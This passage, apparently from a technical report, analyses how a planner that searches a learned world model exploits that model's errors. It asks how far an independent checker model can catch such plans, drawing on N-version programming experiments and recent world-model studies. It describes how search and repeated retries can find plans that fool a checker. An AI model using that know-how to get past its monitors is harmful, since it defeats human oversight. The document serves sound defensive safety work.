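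The proof uses small changes to a policy. At each policy, some direction of change raises a model's score fastest. If the two models' directions differ, some small change raises one score and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout some region, the algebraic form of the scores implies that the two models rank all policies in the same order. The result still holds if the planner considers only policies close to the best, or policies that hardly ever act at random.

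The theorem doesn't cover a planner that picks from a fixed list of several hundred routes. For finite lists, the paper leaves open when two models that rank policies differently can avoid a reversal. The theorem also doesn't cover continuous or partly observable environments, and a real building is both. Nor does it show that a search will find the reversed pair, or that the reversal would do much harm. But it applies to the checker's model as well as the planner's, so adding a second model doesn't make the system impossible to fool.

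A second theorem limits how large a reversal can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference, for any action in any situation, between the probabilities that the two models give to the same outcome. Let ε be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate, in units of reward. Neither model can prefer a policy by more than ε while the other prefers the opposite by more than ε, as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

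H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The horizon is an effective number of steps, because the planner gives less weight to later rewards. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the horizon is 10 steps. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps. As a rule of thumb, a horizon shorter than √(ε/δ) is safe, so planning ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

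The formula gives the tightest limit possible without further information, since the paper constructs a pair of models that reaches it. Other pairs can stay far below it. In one small example with a horizon of 10, the formula's limit on the reversal was 8.8, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66.

A blind spot makes the guarantee almost useless, because δ depends on the single worst prediction. If the robot's model assigns probability 1 to a clear path where a glass door stands, δ is 1. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, little more than one step, even if the model is perfect everywhere else in the building.

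### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers who write several programs to one specification face a simpler version of the problem, in which each program is either right or wrong on a given input. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the mathematics at NASA, for software that performs tasks such as flight control. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models the programs that different programmers might write as a population. The proportion of these programs that fail on input x, written t(x), is also the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on x.

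Now draw two programs independently and give them both a random input. On input x, each program fails with probability t(x), so both fail with probability t(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t),

where E means the average over inputs and Var the variance. If the programs failed independently, the probability would be just E[t]². The variance can't be negative, so on average separately written programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two are equal only if every input is equally hard. The programmers don't have to copy from each other for this to happen. It's enough that some inputs are harder than others.

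Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

The difference is small for the coins but can be large for rare failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. To bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, an engineer who assumed independence would use 5 programs, but the model with shared difficulty requires 17. Eckhardt and Lee had no data and chose the distribution of difficulty themselves, so the example shows only that such a large difference is possible. A later experiment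 by Knight and Leveson supported the prediction that failures would coincide.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that someone might draw. A particular pair may do better than this average, and may even have no failures in common, but an engineer can't infer that just because different people wrote the programs.

The formula also helps explain how a vote differs from a veto. On an input where 60% of programs fail, a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time and a vote of five fails 68% of the time, so adding programs increases the failure rate. If any one of three checkers can veto a plan, a bad plan passes only when all three fail, which happens 22% of the time at the same 60% failure rate.

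Failures can coincide even when the underlying mistakes are unrelated. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a "shutter effect" in which a program's internal errors affect its output only under certain conditions. Suppose two world models each underestimate the robot's braking distance on 10% of floors, independently of each other. The error matters only on the 1% of trips when a pedestrian steps out, so each model fails on 0.1% of trips. Both fail on 0.01% of trips, a hundred times the 0.0001% expected if their failures were independent, because the same pedestrian exposes both errors.

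### Different methods of development

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each program to come from a different method of development. Input x then has two difficulties, tA(x) for programs written by method A and tB(x) for programs written by method B. The same derivation gives

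P(both fail) = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if those inputs tend to be easy for the other method. In theory, two programs can therefore fail together less often than independent programs would.

A mixed pair never does worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs, AA and BB, because tA × tB can't exceed the average of tA² and tB². But it can do worse than the better of the two. If method A fails on 0.1% of inputs and method B on 1%, with no variation in difficulty, two programs from A fail together on one input in a million, and a mixed pair on ten in a million. A different method is worth using only if it reduces shared failures enough to outweigh any loss in quality.

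For certain systems that need only one correct version, such as a veto, Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide the methods among the versions. For a system that needs two correct versions out of three, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can verify in practice.

### A worked example

The same formulas apply to world models if "input" means a situation the robot may face. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and a model built by a given method has a 50% chance of failing in each hard situation and a 0.1% chance in each of the others. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.60%.

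We assume that the checker passes every plan on which its model fails. This overstates the number of missed bad plans, because a checker can reject a bad plan even when its model is wrong. For example, if the model puts the glass door a metre too close, the checker would still stop the robot. The assumption also understates the number of false alarms, since in practice some of the checker's errors will lead it to reject safe plans.

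If a planner's model fails 50% of the time in a hard 1% of situations and 0.1% of the time in the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.60%. When the checker's model comes from the same method, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or 0.25%. This is about 70 times the 0.0036% (0.60% squared) expected if their failures were independent. When the checker's model comes from a method with the same failure rates but a different hard 1%, both fail about 0.0011% of the time, less than a third of the rate expected under independence.

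The table below shows cases between these extremes. In every row, the planner's model and the checker's model each fail in 5,990 situations per million.

| Share of the planner's hard situations that are also hard for the checker | Situations per million in which both fail | Share of the planner's failures that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,501 | 42% |
| Half | 1,256 | 21% |
| One in ten | 260 | 4.3% |
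| One in a hundred | 36 | 0.6% |
| None | 11 | 0.2% |

The figure of 36 holds if the two methods fail independently. They would then share only one in a hundred of their hard situations, the overlap expected by chance. Even an overlap of one in ten makes joint failure seven times as likely.

Even in the top row, the checker catches more than half of the planner's failures, because only half of the models built by the method fail in a given hard situation, so a second model has an even chance of getting it right. If every model built this way failed in all of the hard situations, as every model trained on the same laser scans might fail to detect glass, a second model would catch only about 9% of the planner's failures, nearly all of them in ordinary situations.

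### How search changes the failure rates

The worked example treats situations as random, but a planner influences which situations the robot enters. Suppose again that it compares 100 plans, each with an independent 0.60% chance of depending on a failure of the planner's model. Suppose also that a failure always makes a plan look better than the rest, as when the model omits a glass door and a blocked route looks like a shortcut. The planner will then pick a plan that depends on a failure whenever the list contains one, which happens 45% of the time.

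If the checker's model was built with the same method as the planner's, the checker misses 42% of these plans, and the robot carries out a bad plan in about 19% of searches. A test on random situations would find both models wrong only 0.25% of the time. If different situations are hard for the two models, the checker misses 0.2% of them, and the robot carries out a bad plan in about 0.08% of searches. In both cases, the test on random situations understates the risk by a factor of about 75.

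The assumption that every failure improves a plan's score is extreme. Some failures make a plan look worse, for instance when a model misclassifies a shadow as a wall. The planner then avoids that plan, so the robot misses a good route but isn't led into danger. If only half of the failures improve the score, the planner picks a bad plan in about 26% of searches, which is still more than 40 times the model's ordinary failure rate.

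The factor of 75 comes only from the larger number of bad plans that reach the checker. When errors vary in size, the checker may also catch a smaller share of them, as above, where the share fell from 84% to 27%.

If the planner keeps trying after a rejection, its search can also exploit errors that the two models don't share. If a checker with r = 0 rejects 84% of bad plans, and the planner submits ten bad plans in turn, at least one will pass about 82% of the time, provided the checker's errors on them are unrelated. The repeated attempts in effect make the checker's model part of the search. The risk is smaller if the ten plans are nearly identical, because the checker will tend to reject them all for the same reason. It is greater if the planner learns from each rejection what the checker accepts.

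Tests on plans the planner picked should therefore include any retries. A fairly small test may be enough to reveal a serious overlap. Out of 50 bad plans the planner picked, the checker in the worked example would miss about 21 if it shared all the planner's hard situations, and probably none if its failures were independent. However, an engineer would need thousands of the planner's failures to distinguish independent failures from the even rarer joint failures of two models with different hard situations.

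## Experiments with programs written separately to one specification

Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but not how much more often. To measure this, researchers have had many people, and more recently many AI systems, write programs to the same specification, and have then run all the versions on the same inputs. The results are relevant to independent checks because any two of the programs can stand for a planner's model and a checker's.

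### The origins of N-version programming

In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which programmers separately write several programs to one specification. Hardware engineers already ran several copies of a circuit and took the majority result, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes.

Separately written programs were in use by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

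Some supporters also hoped to save money, arguing that voting would make up for lighter testing of each version. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), pointed out that all these arguments depend on the assumption that separately written programs rarely make the same mistake. Two earlier experiments couldn't test this assumption because the researchers counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed on it.

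### Twenty-seven versions and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson used a small but realistic problem from an aerospace company, the Launch Interceptor program. It receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, tests them against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. One condition is whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. They could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. The cases were different for each program, because testing every program on the same set might have removed the faults they had in common.

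Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted versions on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. They estimated that these inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use, since most radar scans in practice show nothing new.

The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs, or 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

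Some coincident failures would occur even if the programs failed independently. To calculate how many, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. The probability that no version fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one version fails comes from the same rates. The probability that two or more versions fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, and the expected number of coincident failures over n inputs is nP. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, puts this number at 127, about a tenth of what Knight and Leveson observed.

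To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed number. If the failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time. It was 100.51.

The number of shared failures varied widely between pairs of programs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, so version 20 would have caught none of version 8's failures. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure. Version 9, also from Virginia, failed on 53 inputs and shared only two of these failures with any program from Irvine, so almost any Irvine program would have been an excellent checker for it.

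### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections one by one.

The critics mainly objected that the students had worked too casually, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. Better evidence came from NASA, where a group led by Eckhardt, which included Kelly, tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

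Avizienis and Lyu cited an experiment with six programs, each written in a different language, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that faults don't have to be identical to make programs fail on the same input, and that nobody had tested those six programs for independence.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and their own was 64 pages. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike. Any design that compares versions step by step has this problem, because the versions must share the same steps.

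Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, so two versions with different wrong answers should not count as a failure of the system. Knight and Leveson said that a system also fails if it produces no result when it needs one. That seems right for a missile interceptor, but Joseph's point is stronger for a delivery robot, which can usually stop when its models disagree. However, if the models only answer yes or no, two models that are both wrong about a question always give the same answer.

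Bishop, who was not part of the dispute, makes a criticism that may be more serious. He notes that the Launch Interceptor specification contains many "or" conditions, which produce the shutter effect and so expose errors in several programs at once. He calculates that this could make coincident failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, so the program may be close to a worst case. He still accepts the main finding, which was supported by later experiments where the effect was weaker.

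### Why separate programmers made the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs. About half involved two or more programs. One common fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the rest of the code was different. Whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

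Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes when the angle is near zero. Angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians have cosines that agree to five decimal places, so a program that compares numbers with limited precision treats the angles as equal.

Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with other versions.

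Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found two explanations for the coincident failures. Sometimes programmers made equivalent logical errors because part of the problem was hard. Other errors seemed unrelated but caused failures on the same special inputs, because those inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution. The researchers concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would not have helped much.

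In other experiments the specification was the main source of common faults. Bishop describes one with three programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes, and 10 of the 18 faults that remained were from the specification. In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor protection programs, and all seven faults found when the programs were compared came from omissions or ambiguities in the specification. Five of these faults each occurred in only one program, so the teams didn't always misread the specification in the same way.

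One remedy is to write several specifications. Kelly and Avizienis used three, each in a different language, but Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote all three and so could have put the same misunderstanding of the problem into each. Different people may write specifications that require different things, and then two programs can disagree even though each meets its own specification.

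Bishop also reports an experiment in which researchers took early versions of the reactor protection programs and switched on faults in pairs. Some pairs caused far fewer coincident failures than independence predicts, which made the two programs better checks on each other. In these pairs, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the programs could never both be wrong at once. Littlewood and Miller's formula allows for this kind of negative correlation. A robot's designers might try to produce it by pairing a model that tends to miss obstacles with one that tends to report obstacles that aren't there, though the second model would cause false alarms.

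Another form of diversity, which takes less work than writing several programs, is to run one program on varied inputs. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, describes work with Paul Ammann on the faulty Launch Interceptor programs. They mapped the inputs around a failure and found regions where the program always failed, some vastly smaller than others. They then moved each radar point a small distance in a random direction and ran the same program again. The new input nearly always fell outside the failure region for some faults, but often stayed inside it for others.

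This suggests that an own-model check would be more useful if it also tried slightly different inputs. If a plan looks good only when the pedestrian is exactly 2.00 metres away, running the robot's own model at 1.95 and 2.05 metres would reveal the problem. The extra runs wouldn't help with a blind spot such as the glass door.

### When correct programs disagree

In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed that two programs can disagree even when neither contains a mistake, whenever they base decisions on comparing numbers of finite precision.

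Suppose a robot may enter only gaps at least 0.8 metres wide. One program adds the distances across a gap from left to right and gets 0.8000001. Another adds them from right to left and gets 0.7999999. Both results are accurate enough for any practical purpose, but the first program sends the robot into the gap and the second sends it on a different route. From then on their outputs may have little in common. Allowing a tolerance of a centimetre doesn't solve the problem, because two results can also fall on either side of 0.79 metres.

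Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers. This reduced the number of small rounding differences mistaken for failures but made the programs slightly less independent.

Programs can disagree when several answers are equally good. In Bishop's example, two trains approach a junction, and a program can stop either one and let the other pass. If the programs vote separately on each signal, the result may not match any program's plan, so they must vote on a complete set of signals. Bishop observes that most industrial uses of N-version programming avoid this problem. Reactor protection systems, for example, can tolerate disagreement in a borderline case because either shutting down or waiting a moment would be safe.

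### Several versions or one good version

Using several programs may be better than using one, even if they don't fail independently. According to Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Les Hatton's 1997 article "N-Version Design Versus One Good Version" also found that versions didn't fail independently, but argued that combining them could still make a system usefully more reliable. The relevant comparison is with a single program developed for the same money.

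Knight and Leveson's data support part of this argument. In their reply to the critics, they report that three versions voting together failed on average about 40 times per million inputs, while a single version failed about 700 times. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million. Voting therefore failed nearly 40 times as often as independence predicts, but still about 17 times less often than a single version. Someone who preferred a single program would have to show that spending the money for two more programs on the first one could make it 17 times more reliable.

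Other experiments give very different figures. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, three versions voting together failed about a quarter as often as a single version. In a later aircraft control experiment, with more testing and a better process for correcting the specification, three versions failed about one-thirteenth as often as one. Bishop concludes that diversity gives the most confidence when each program is already likely to be free of faults, because two correct programs can then outvote a faulty one.

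The most favourable results come from *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005). In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong each used a corrected specification to write the program NASA had used 17 years earlier, which estimates a vehicle's acceleration from sensors that may fail. Only four programs failed on any of 100,000 inputs, and there were 57 coincident failures.

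Cai and colleagues estimate that three versions are 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than one, which is too high for a majority vote. They assume that three versions fail about an eleventh as often as two versions fail together. But a majority vote fails if any two versions fail, and three versions contain three pairs, so the vote should fail about three times as often as a single pair. Their raw counts give about 0.3 failures per 100,000 inputs for three versions and 139 for one, which makes three versions about 460 times more reliable.

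That is still a large improvement, and the total number of coincident failures was close to the 63 or so expected if the programs failed independently. But two of the programs failed together 25 times when chance would give about 8, while another two never failed together when chance would give about 17. With only four faulty programs, the result could easily have been different.

Some mistakes recurred 17 years later, in another country and another programming language. For example, the program had to keep only the last 12 bits of each sensor reading, but 11 of 20 teams in the NASA experiment and 4 of 34 in Hong Kong left out this step.

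### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues used coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each combination produced one program, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200-case test.

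On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.20).

Most of the coincident failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

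The mistake appeared in all three languages and in agents from several vendors. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Only the programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. Here "hard" seems more accurate, since whether points fit inside a circle has only one answer.

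Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages do not show how voting affected different inputs. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs, including the worst one, all failing on the same 419 inputs. The table below separates these inputs from the rest.

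| Inputs | Average failures of one program | Average failures of three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 inputs on which 18 programs fail | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | Less than 0.1 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that occurred in only one program, most of which came from the program with 10,469 failures. It removed only about a sixth of the failures that 18 programs shared. A rule that stopped whenever any of the three programs disagreed would have caught more of the shared failures, missing about 20 on average, because only 5% of the groups consist entirely of those 18 programs. But it would also have stopped whenever only one program was wrong.

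Voting could still be useful even though 27 programs never failed, because the acceptance test couldn't identify them. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Even one that fails on 10,469 in a million has a 12% chance.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

The repetition used only one programming task. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve language models on 224 problems from programming contests (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*). They used five programming languages and three styles of prompt, including one that asked for unconventional solutions. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests.

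On average, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time. Three programs voting did so 90% of the time, and five did so 91% of the time. To judge these gains, Nogueira and colleagues calculated

effectiveness = (actual gain from voting) / (gain expected if failures were independent).

An effectiveness of 1 would mean that voting helped as much as independence predicts. The table below gives the results.

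| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same language model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different language models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Changing the language model helped much more than changing the programming language, and changing the prompt hardly helped. The choice of models mattered even more. Combinations of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Five programs from one pair of weak models did worse together than the two models did on average alone.

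These figures depend on a simple definition of independence that treats all tests of one kind as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make failures coincide. Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary and extreme inputs separately to reduce this effect, and found that failures overlapped more on the extreme inputs.

They also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which was to decide which values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most contained the same mistake, which was to use overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the arrangement of the values. An engineer who compared only the failure patterns would have overestimated how differently the programs worked.

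No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which its programs passed the basic tests, and the strongest pair solved 97%. This supports the case for one good version when it is clearly better than the others. A weaker program can still be useful as a checker, because a checker with a veto can only stop the strong program's output, whereas two weak programs in a majority vote can overrule it.

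### What carries over to world models

In these experiments, the specification allowed only one right answer for each input, whereas several plans can be acceptable for a planner's task. If one robot's model produces a route to the left of a pillar and another's produces a route to the right, the disagreement doesn't show that either model is wrong, and a route midway between them would hit the pillar. A checker should therefore predict what will happen under the proposed plan instead of comparing it with a plan of its own.

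A designer still has to decide how large a difference between the two models' predictions should count as a disagreement. For example, one model may predict that the robot will stop 50 centimetres from a wall, and the other 40. A narrower tolerance catches more errors but causes more false alarms. The experiments offer little guidance on this choice, because the researchers counted any difference from the reference program as a failure and didn't measure how often a checker would have stopped a correct program.

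Voting also worked so well in some of the experiments because some programs were faultless. Six of Knight and Leveson's programs and 27 of the coding agents' never failed, so a group of three often contained two correct programs. No world model of a real building is right about everything in it, so designers have to rely on their models being wrong about different things rather than on most of them being correct.

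A learned world model usually has no detailed specification, but its training data serves a similar purpose. An omission in the data may be harder to find than one in a specification, because engineers can discuss a six-page specification line by line but can't do this with millions of laser scans.

Comparing models before use may therefore be as valuable as comparing them in operation. Bishop reports that running the reactor protection programs against each other revealed 31 of 33 distinct faults. The researchers investigated every disagreement instead of assuming that the majority was right, since the majority can be wrong when two programs share a mistake. Two teams could compare their world models on recorded trips in the same way, though this would not reveal a glass door missing from both models.

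Finally, the experiments used random inputs, so they don't measure the effect of a planner's search. Suppose a planner's search led it to the 419 inputs on which 18 of the coding agents' programs fail. If the planner used one of those 18 programs as its model and the checker used one picked at random from the remaining 47, the checker would have the same error 36% of the time, however rare those inputs were in ordinary use.

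## Experiments with planners that search learned world models

Researchers measure the effect of a planner's search by giving the planner a learned world model, carrying out its plans in a simulator and comparing the results with the model's predictions. The simulator stands in for the real world, so they can try many plans from exactly the same starting point.

### How a longer search can make a plan worse

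Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested three published world models that learned from camera images. These models reduce each image to a list of numbers, called features, and predict how an action will change them. A plan's predicted score is the distance between the features predicted for the end of the plan and those of the goal image, so lower is better.

In their main test, called Wall, an agent has to get from one room to another through a single door. The world model is DINO-WM, and the planner uses the cross-entropy method, as in the delivery robot example. In each round, the planner compares 300 plans of 25 actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and draws 300 new plans from a bell curve fitted to them. After 30 rounds, the agent carries out the plan at the centre of the curve.

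Tian and colleagues carried out the central plan after every iteration of the search, not just the last, on 148 problems. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after the usual 30. The predicted cost kept falling over those 30 iterations, even as the plans got worse. On 122 of the problems, the plan from at least one iteration succeeded, but the plan from iteration 30 failed on 64 of these. When they extended the search to 60 iterations, the success rate fell to 28%.

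This happens because the search keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost, which favours good plans but also plans that the model overrates. Early in the search, the candidates differ greatly in quality, so the selection mostly favours good plans. Later the candidates are more alike, so the model's errors have more influence on which ones survive. Tian and colleagues measured this by carrying out 50 candidates from a given iteration. At iteration 10, a candidate with a predicted cost 10 points lower than another's had a true cost about 8.5 points lower. At iteration 20, the true difference was only 4.4 points.

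They repeated the test with thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that the search had solved at some point. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Model exploitation was therefore common in these systems, but some planners were barely affected.

### What the model's own scores reveal

A check that uses the planner's own world model would have to recognise failing plans by their predicted cost. Tian and colleagues tested whether this is possible on problems that an earlier iteration had solved, where some later plans still worked and others no longer did. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working plan scores better than a randomly chosen failing one. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. On Wall,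 the predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51.

Checking whether the predicted ending resembled the training data didn't work either (0.47). The planner had already searched for plans with a convincing predicted ending, so the endings looked realistic whether or not the plans worked. Two scores based on the planned actions did slightly better, at 0.61 and 0.63, because some failing plans on Wall used larger actions than any in the training data. On another task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, nearly all actions were of normal size, and these scores reached at most 0.56.

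Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated errors in the prediction from errors in the score on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. When they scored the image that the simulator actually reached, the score distinguished successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When they scored the model's prediction of that image, the AUROC was 0.54. The measure of distance from the goal was sound, so the planner needed better predictions rather than a better goal.

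### Comparing the remedies

Tian and colleagues tried several ways of repairing the planner on Wall. The most successful one that left the world model unchanged was a "round-trip check", which uses a small neural network called an inverse model. This network takes two successive states and estimates the action that led from one to the other.

To check a plan, the system uses the world model to predict the states the plan will pass through. The inverse model then estimates the actions that would lead from each state to the next, and the system compares these with the planned actions. It penalizes the plan in proportion to the mismatch.

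The inverse model estimates the sum of each block of five actions, not every action separately, because the world model predicts only one state per block and many blocks lead to the same state. For example, an agent in an open room ends up in the same place whether it goes right and then up or up and then right. On TwoRoom, another task with a door, a network could estimate the sum almost perfectly, but its estimates of single actions were no better than always guessing the average.

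The table below shows how often the final plan succeeded on Wall with each remedy.

| Remedy | What it changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 39% |
| Action limits | Keeps each action within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Early stopping | Ends the search after a number of iterations chosen on separate problems | 56% |
| Ensemble | Penalises disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
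| Inverse model for single actions | Penalises a mismatch in any of the five actions | 64% |
| Round-trip check | Penalises a mismatch in the sum of the five actions | 76% |
| Corrected labels | Trains the world model further on corrected data | 82% |

The round-trip check takes little compute. On Wall, the inverse model took 4.5 minutes to train and added 0.2% to planning time. The ensemble needed four more predictors and solved fewer problems, and the gap in problems solved is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). However, this comparison comes from one task with one world model.

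The check helped most where the search had done the most damage. Across fourteen settings, the gain in success had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the share of solved problems that the planner lost. Five of the six planners that lost few problems did worse with the check. Some of these drops were tiny, but in a task of pushing a T-shaped block, success fell from 67% to 52%. The penalty probably steered the planner away from good plans there, as a false alarm would. A checker can therefore become less useful, or even harmful, as the planner improves.

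A more accurate world model isn't always harder to exploit, though. When Tian and colleagues recalibrated the TwoRoom model, its average prediction error fell by about four fifths, but the share of solved problems that the planner lost rose from 7% to 10%.

### Mislabelled data and a reversed question

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. The data recorded each moment as an image and a stored position. In the images, an action of size 1 moved the agent two units, but the stored position changed by only one. The world model learned both rates. Its error on test data looked normal, but it predicted only half the true change in the agent's position after an action. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

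With corrected positions from the simulator, success rose to 82% and the share of solved problems that the planner lost fell from 52% to 5%. Correcting the positions from the images alone worked about as well. More training on the original labels hardly helped. On a set of 50 problems, success was 42% after this training and 84% after the same training on corrected labels.

This may explain why the ensemble helped less than the inverse model did. All five predictors estimate where an action will lead. If they learn from the same mislabelled positions, they will all underestimate the distance, and there will be no disagreement to penalise. The ensemble still raised success from 39% to 61%, so the predictors probably did not share every error that the planner exploited.

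The inverse model learned from the same recordings as the world model, so its data did not make it independent. But it performs a different task, estimating which action would explain a given change, and it can detect a problem without information about how far the agent really moves. In the recordings, the size of a change is related to the size of the action. A plan that exploits the fault combines an ordinary change with an unusually large action, so the inverse model estimates a smaller action than the planned one. The planner had searched for a convincing ending, and until the check was added, its score did not reward keeping the actions consistent with the predicted states.

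A second model can therefore catch some errors even when it shares the planner's data, if it predicts something different. This independence is limited because the inverse model takes the planner's predictions as input. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that driving forward will take the robot smoothly across the lobby, but a glass door is in the way. An inverse model would estimate from this prediction that the robot was driving forward, which matches the plan, so the check would add almost no penalty.

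### Disagreement within an ensemble

Ensembles are the older remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual method, in which engineers train M models and measure how much their predictions for an action a in a state s differ:

u(s, a) = (1/M) × Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²,

where fₘ is the prediction of model m and μ is the average prediction. PETS, a system from 2018, made planning with such ensembles popular. MOReL, from 2020, used disagreement between pairs of models to identify unknown states, and MOPO, from the same year, subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. The last two were designed for learning from recorded data, where the system can't try an action to find out whether the model was right.

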